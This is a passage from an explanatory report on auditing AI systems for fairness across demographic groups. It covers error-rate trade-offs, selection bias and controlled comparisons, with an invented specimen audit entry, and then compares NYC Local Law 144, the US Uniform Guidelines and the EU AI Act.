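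To equalise the two rates, the court could detain about 167 people from Group B whose risk is only 20%, while releasing everyone in Group A with the same risk. Or it could release about 286 of the high-risk people in Group A and none in Group B. A third way is to make the scores worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) tried this on the COMPAS data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The original scores ranked people about equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. Blurring the scores of Black defendants enough to bring their false positive rate down to that of white defendants also cut the AUC for Black defendants to 0.57, barely better than chance.

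Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, find that a model is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups, even with plentiful data that represent the population, correct labels, and predictions as good as its inputs allow. Performance can vary because the groups themselves differ, for instance because of unequal living conditions. In the court example, the program predicts correctly for 70% of Group A and 75% of Group B. A prediction based on a 60% risk is wrong more often than one based on a 20% risk, and more of Group A has a 60% risk.

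The kind of difference between the groups determines which comparison is informative. The examples in this table are invented.

| How the groups differ | Example | Who should get equal results from an ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| Their characteristics | One group is older, but age carries the same risk in both | People with the same characteristics |
| How common the outcome is | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same on a scan | People with the same true outcome, if the model doesn't use group membership |
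| An unrecorded cause | One group breathes dirtier air, which nobody measured | People with the same score, if the model uses group membership |
| How the outcome appears | Equally common disease causes different symptoms | People with the same score, if the model uses group membership |

Equal true and false positive rates are therefore a natural test only in the second case.

### When the data leave people out

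Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to enter the data, and it can make both gaps and equal results misleading. In one of their simulations, Pfohl and colleagues included 80% of the negative cases from each group, but 50% of the positive cases from one group and 25% from the other.

Suppose those were the rates at which a hospital's records captured healthy and sick people, and 200 of every 1,000 people in each group were sick. The records would show 100 sick and 640 healthy people in the first group, a sickness rate of 14%, and 50 sick and 640 healthy people in the second, a rate of 7%. A model could learn those rates perfectly and pass a calibration test on the same records, yet underestimate the true 20% risk in both groups, especially the second. An auditor can't detect this from the records alone and has to know something about who goes for tests.

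The damage depends on why people are missing. If selection depends only on characteristics the model uses, its predictions can still hold for everyone. If selection depends only on the outcome, the scores will be wrong, but equally wrong for each group. The problem is serious when selection depends on both outcome and group, as in the simulation.

### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state their assumptions about what causes the differences between groups, and add a controlled comparison to the usual results by group. The auditor chooses something to hold constant, such as age or the risk score, and reweights everyone in the data to match the group's mix of it. The statistic is then

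unexplained difference = group's performance − performance of everyone, reweighted to match the group

In the court example, half of Group A scores 60%, compared with 37.5% of all defendants. Reweighting all defendants to the same half-and-half mix gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%. This equals Group A's accuracy, so the gap comes entirely from the mix of scores.

Suppose the program is faulty, and only 45% of the people in Group A with a score of 60% would reoffend. Group A's accuracy falls to 62.5%, while the reweighted figure is 65%, which leaves 2.5 points unexplained. That difference looks small for such a serious fault, partly because "everyone" includes Group A.

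The method found that differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial groups and the whole population when a model predicted income from census data. In a second census task, predicting public health coverage, these differences generally didn't explain much of the gap, and adding race to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A controlled comparison can show no gap between groups even when there is discrimination. As in the earlier loan example, a score can be calibrated for a group while a bank using it turns away members who would repay. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes how a bank could do this to Black applicants on purpose, by judging everyone only by their postcode. Comparing applicants with the same score would not reveal the discrimination. Auditors should therefore also publish the uncontrolled gap and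 explain why each factor they held constant was a legitimate reason for different results.

Base rates rarely explain everything in practice. They explained much of the variation in the Boston emergency department, but not all of it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups where 8% to 61% of people had the condition. But in one subgroup the AUC, which doesn't depend directly on the base rate, was 0.19 lower than for everyone else.

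### Why the gap may still matter

A defendant who would not reoffend has a one-in-three chance of detention in Group A and a one-in-seven chance in Group B. The calibration of the scores does not reduce this burden.

Philosophers disagree about what differences between groups imply for fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that different base rates give a court no reason to use different thresholds, and that different thresholds would be unfair to people with the same risk. It allows them when an error, such as wrongful detention, does more harm to members of one group. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. For example, Group A might have two false positives for every false negative, while Group B has two for every three false negatives. Hellman thinks such a difference is a reason to suspect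 unfairness but isn't itself unfair.

Others, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, start from how the groups came to differ. Grant observes that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the traits that predict good outcomes, so a low-risk person from a poor neighbourhood has trouble proving that they are low-risk. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

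The last test is the most useful for an auditor because someone can check it. If better information about Group A would separate the people who will reoffend from those who won't, the gap results partly from a choice not to collect that information. The base rate also needs scrutiny if it comes from arrest records. Even when the model is not flawed, the court can still reconsider whether a 60% risk justifies detention.

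### Responding to a gap

The auditor should first check the demographic and outcome labels. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used health program that treated past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had received less care, so they scored lower than equally ill white patients. An audit that used spending as the true outcome would have missed the problem. Instruments can be wrong too. In another study they cite, a fingertip sensor missed dangerously low oxygen levels three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

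Faulty outcome labels don't always harm a model equally. To imitate underdiagnosis, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled a quarter of one group's positive images as negative. The model's performance on that group didn't fall significantly when the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, but fell more as they became easier to distinguish. For a medical model, specialists can check the labels by re-examining a random sample from the affected group without seeing the model's predictions.

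If the labels prove accurate, the organisation should gather more cases from the group and repeat the test. If a mistake could cause serious harm, it should add human review or suspend the system for that group without waiting for the new result.

The next step is to find the cause. If a model has got worse since moving to a new hospital, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) can search for the patients most affected and test which changes in the data explain the decline. But automatic diagnosis can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues' tool correctly identified the cause of a disparity in all 144 of their controlled simulations. When they gave it the wrong columns of data, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

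The remedy should match the cause and target the error that does the most harm. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues prioritize missed cases, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock is associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6%. If the cause is a poor sensor, the hospital needs a better one, and retraining the model may not help much.

Technical fixes vary a lot in reliability. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs, while recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in only 19. But separate thresholds mean treating people with the same score differently, which needs its own justification. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) found that combinations of fixes generally worked on artificial data, but some were useless or harmful on a real clinical task. Results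 also depend on which groups the developer uses for the fix. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some groupings greatly improved a model, while others left it substantially worse than ordinary training.

### A specimen report entry

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue that auditors should document their choices and the reasons for them, because those choices affect the results. The invented entry below is for the hospital that wants software to transcribe patients' calls. It counts a call as an error if the software gets a drug name wrong.

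| Group | Callers | Calls with an error | 95% interval | Significantly worse than other callers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,000 | 8% | 7% to 9% | |
| Caribbean accent | 240 | 15% | 11% to 20% | Yes |
| Any speech disability | 80 | 25% | 17% to 35% | Yes |
| Speech disability, aged 70 or over | 24 | 33% | 18% to 53% | Yes |
| Black women | 300 | 9% | 6% to 13% | No |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
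| Axes and categories | Accent or dialect (6 categories), first language (4), speech disability (3), age (3), gender (3), race and ethnicity (7). Callers described themselves. |
| Sample | 9,000 calls from 7,400 people. We used one randomly chosen call per person. |
| People left out | 1,400 callers who didn't answer the demographic questions, and an unknown number who hung up before the software finished. Some of those who hung up stutter, so the error rate for speech disability is probably too low. |
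| Tests run | We chose four groups before seeing the results and compared each with all other callers. We used the Wilson interval and a Bonferroni limit of 0.0125. We tested no other combinations. |
| Cells withheld | Separate results for stuttering and for other speech disabilities. Fewer than 20 callers had another speech disability, and readers could work out their result by subtraction if we published the one for stuttering. |
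| Assumptions | Callers in different groups mention equally difficult drug names. We haven't checked this. |
| Claims not supported | That the software works equally well for Black women, whose error rate could be as high as 13%. That age makes errors more likely for people with speech disabilities, since we didn't compare older and younger people within that group. That the software is safe for groups we didn't test. |
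| Next steps | Recheck the transcripts for the three groups with high error rates, recruit more callers with speech disabilities, and send their calls to a nurse in the meantime. |

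## What audit laws require, and at what level of detail

Employers who audit their hiring software to comply with a law will mostly calculate only what that law requires. New York City's Local Law 144 requires more than most because it makes employers publish results for combinations of race and sex.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the calculations the auditor must make.

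The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The categories come from the EEO-1, the form larger employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combinations. The rule doesn't cover age or disability, and it treats "Asian" as a single category.

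When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews the top 20 scorers, 15 of them men. The published impact ratio is 1, but women's interview rate divided by men's is 0.33.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data. In the city's sample report, the lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women. It is based on 17 applicants, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. Because these women are 0.7% of the sample, the auditor could omit their ratio, and then no ratio in the table would be below 0.8. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate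 the missing ratio.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the employer may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

The rule also lets auditors pool historical data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule doesn't set a minimum share of the data that must come from that employer or require separate results for each job.

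### What a compliant report reveals and misses

Here is part of an invented report on a screening tool, with data pooled from a bank and a warehouse company. For brevity, all the applicants are white, Black or Asian.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 496 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 472 | 47% | 0.95 |
| White | 1,200 | 600 | 50% | 1.00 |
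| Black | 400 | 176 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Asian | 400 | 192 | 48% | 0.96 |
| White men | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.76 |
| Asian men | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Asian women | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |

The report shows the low rate for Black women, which separate audits by sex and by race would have missed. The trial court in the GM case refused to make this comparison by race and sex combined.

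But suppose the tool shortlisted 62 of the 100 Asian women who applied to the warehouse and only 34 of the 100 who applied to the bank. The bank's white men were still shortlisted at a rate of 50%, so the ratio for Asian women at the bank is 0.68, but pooling the bank's data with the warehouse's hides this. The tables that the law requires also wouldn't show differences among Asian applicants. Suppose 50 of them are Korean and the tool shortlisted 14 of those 50, or 28%, compared with 51% of the other Asian applicants.

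The report must also give the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far these people could change a group's result:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

With 150 unknown applicants, the selection rate for Black men could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. If the auditor also reported that the tool shortlisted 60 of the 150, the range would narrow to 34% to 62%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this number, which takes the auditor almost no extra work to report.

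### How employers have responded

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply if it says its recruiters give more weight to something else.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because they can't see which employers use a covered tool. In the paper, "null compliance" refers to this situation.

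Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found reports from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found a corresponding 2024 report for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year.

An impact ratio below 0.8 appeared in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios were in the results by race or by race and sex together, not in those by sex alone. The 2% exemption often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for Native Americans.

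Missing demographic labels make the better-looking results hard to trust. In audits that disclosed the number of applicants with unknown demographics, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all those applicants belonged to the group in question. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants.

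Because of pooling, readers also often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and 62% of the audits didn't identify the job. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. A job applicant could easily mistake such an audit for evidence about the company that posted it.

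The rule allows artificial "test data" when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results don't measure how the tool treats anyone.

New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The December 2025 review criticised how the city handled complaints and found errors in its compliance checks. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

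The law's categories may soon need replacing. The city defines them as those that employers must report on the EEO-1, a form the EEOC has required since 1966. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the form (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It argues that the form burdens employers too much for what it adds (EEOC, 2026). If the EEOC abolishes the form, the city will probably have to write its own list, and could then choose finer categories.

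### The Uniform Guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies jointly adopted in 1978. The guidelines interpret Title VII but are not part of it. Title VII bans "disparate impact", which happens when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it.

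Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice has a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The statute sets no numerical threshold for disparate impact, such as four-fifths.

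Under the guidelines, employers should keep records for each job and check at least once a year for adverse impact on each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce.

The guidelines don't require employers to compare subgroups that combine race and sex, such as Black women and white men, according to the agencies' official questions and answers from 1979. The agencies reasoned that an objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or either sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. The hypothetical programs earlier show how this reasoning can fail, since two penalties that each pass the four-fifths test can add up to one that doesn't. However, the agencies added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might be a sign of discrimination.

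The courts have been stricter than the guidelines about individual stages of hiring. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced overall result does not protect an employer when a single stage, such as a test, screens out one group.

### What the 2025 executive order changed

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority. The EEOC then stopped its disparate-impact investigations, citing the order, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

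The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further in June, concluding that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. In July the OPM, which manages the federal civil service, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines.

None of this changed Title VII, because an executive order can't repeal a statute and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, as a lawyer told SHRM, an association for human resources staff. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex.

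States are also adding rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The risk to employers has therefore moved from federal investigators to private lawsuits and to state and local law. An audit is still useful evidence in both, but employers can no longer expect the EEOC to request it.

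### Measuring each position separately

Bommasani and colleagues found failures at individual positions that did not show up in the vendor's pooled figures. They recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and they argue that the Uniform Guidelines already require this.

They point out that New York's guidance seems to require the opposite. In its worked example, a vendor provides data from several employers, and the auditor appears to combine it all into one table.

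The recommendation is right, but it is hard to combine with the city's requirement to cross race with sex. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, about 86 of them from people who said they were Black. If half of those were women, the auditor would have data on 43 Black women. By the formula given earlier, the auditor would need about 110 to have a good chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.8 when the comparison group's selection rate is 58%. A law could reasonably require published results for broad groups at each position, and for combinations of race and sex pooled over the positions that share a model.

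Correcting for multiple tests may also matter less to a regulator than to a researcher. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EEOC could investigate any employer with a failing position, so the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people or groups the system is intended to be used on.

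The provider's technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for those specific people or groups, and the instructions for use must cover its performance for them "when appropriate". These documents go to regulators and customers, so a rejected applicant will not normally see the results.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights and name the groups likely to be affected. This requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private company that screens job applicants generally doesn't have to do this assessment.

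The duties for hiring software apply from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them from August 2026. The Act doesn't say which demographic traits to examine, how finely to divide them or which fairness measure to use. It leaves technical detail to European standards, and delays in writing those were a main reason for the postponement. Until the EU adopts a standard on bias, a provider that tests only men against women could argue that it has complied. A regulator could reply that EU law also prohibits discrimination by race, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation.

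A provider has less reason to test combinations, because the EU's highest court has ruled much as the American trial court did in the GM case. In Parris v. Trinity College Dublin (2016), a gay lecturer wanted a survivor's pension for his partner. The scheme paid one only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, and Parris was already over 60 when Ireland first recognised civil partnerships. The court found no discrimination by age or sexual orientation alone, and held that the two combined therefore could not amount to discrimination.

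### Laws that name combinations

Some newer laws recognise intersectional discrimination. Senate Bill 1137, in force since January 2025, states that California's civil rights laws protect people from discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics, but it doesn't require anyone to test for such discrimination.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as race, but states that this creates no duty to collect data on any protected ground except sex. A Black woman can therefore claim pay discrimination as a Black woman, but the directive doesn't require her employer to collect the data on race that would help her prove it.

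The three main sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Local Law 144 | Uniform Guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Sex, and seven racial and ethnic categories | Sex, and five racial and ethnic groups | No list |
| Race and sex combined | Required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Pooling | Allowed across jobs and employers | Job by job, with wider evidence if numbers are small | No rule |
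| Small groups | Auditor may omit the impact ratio below 2% of the data | No yearly check below 2% of the labour force or workforce | No exemption |
| Pass mark | None | Four-fifths, as a rule of thumb | None |

The two 2% exemptions can have opposite effects on the same group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the local labour force but only 1% of an employer's applicants, perhaps because the employer has a reputation for turning its members away. The Uniform Guidelines would still call for a yearly check on that group, but Local Law 144 would let the auditor leave out its impact ratio.
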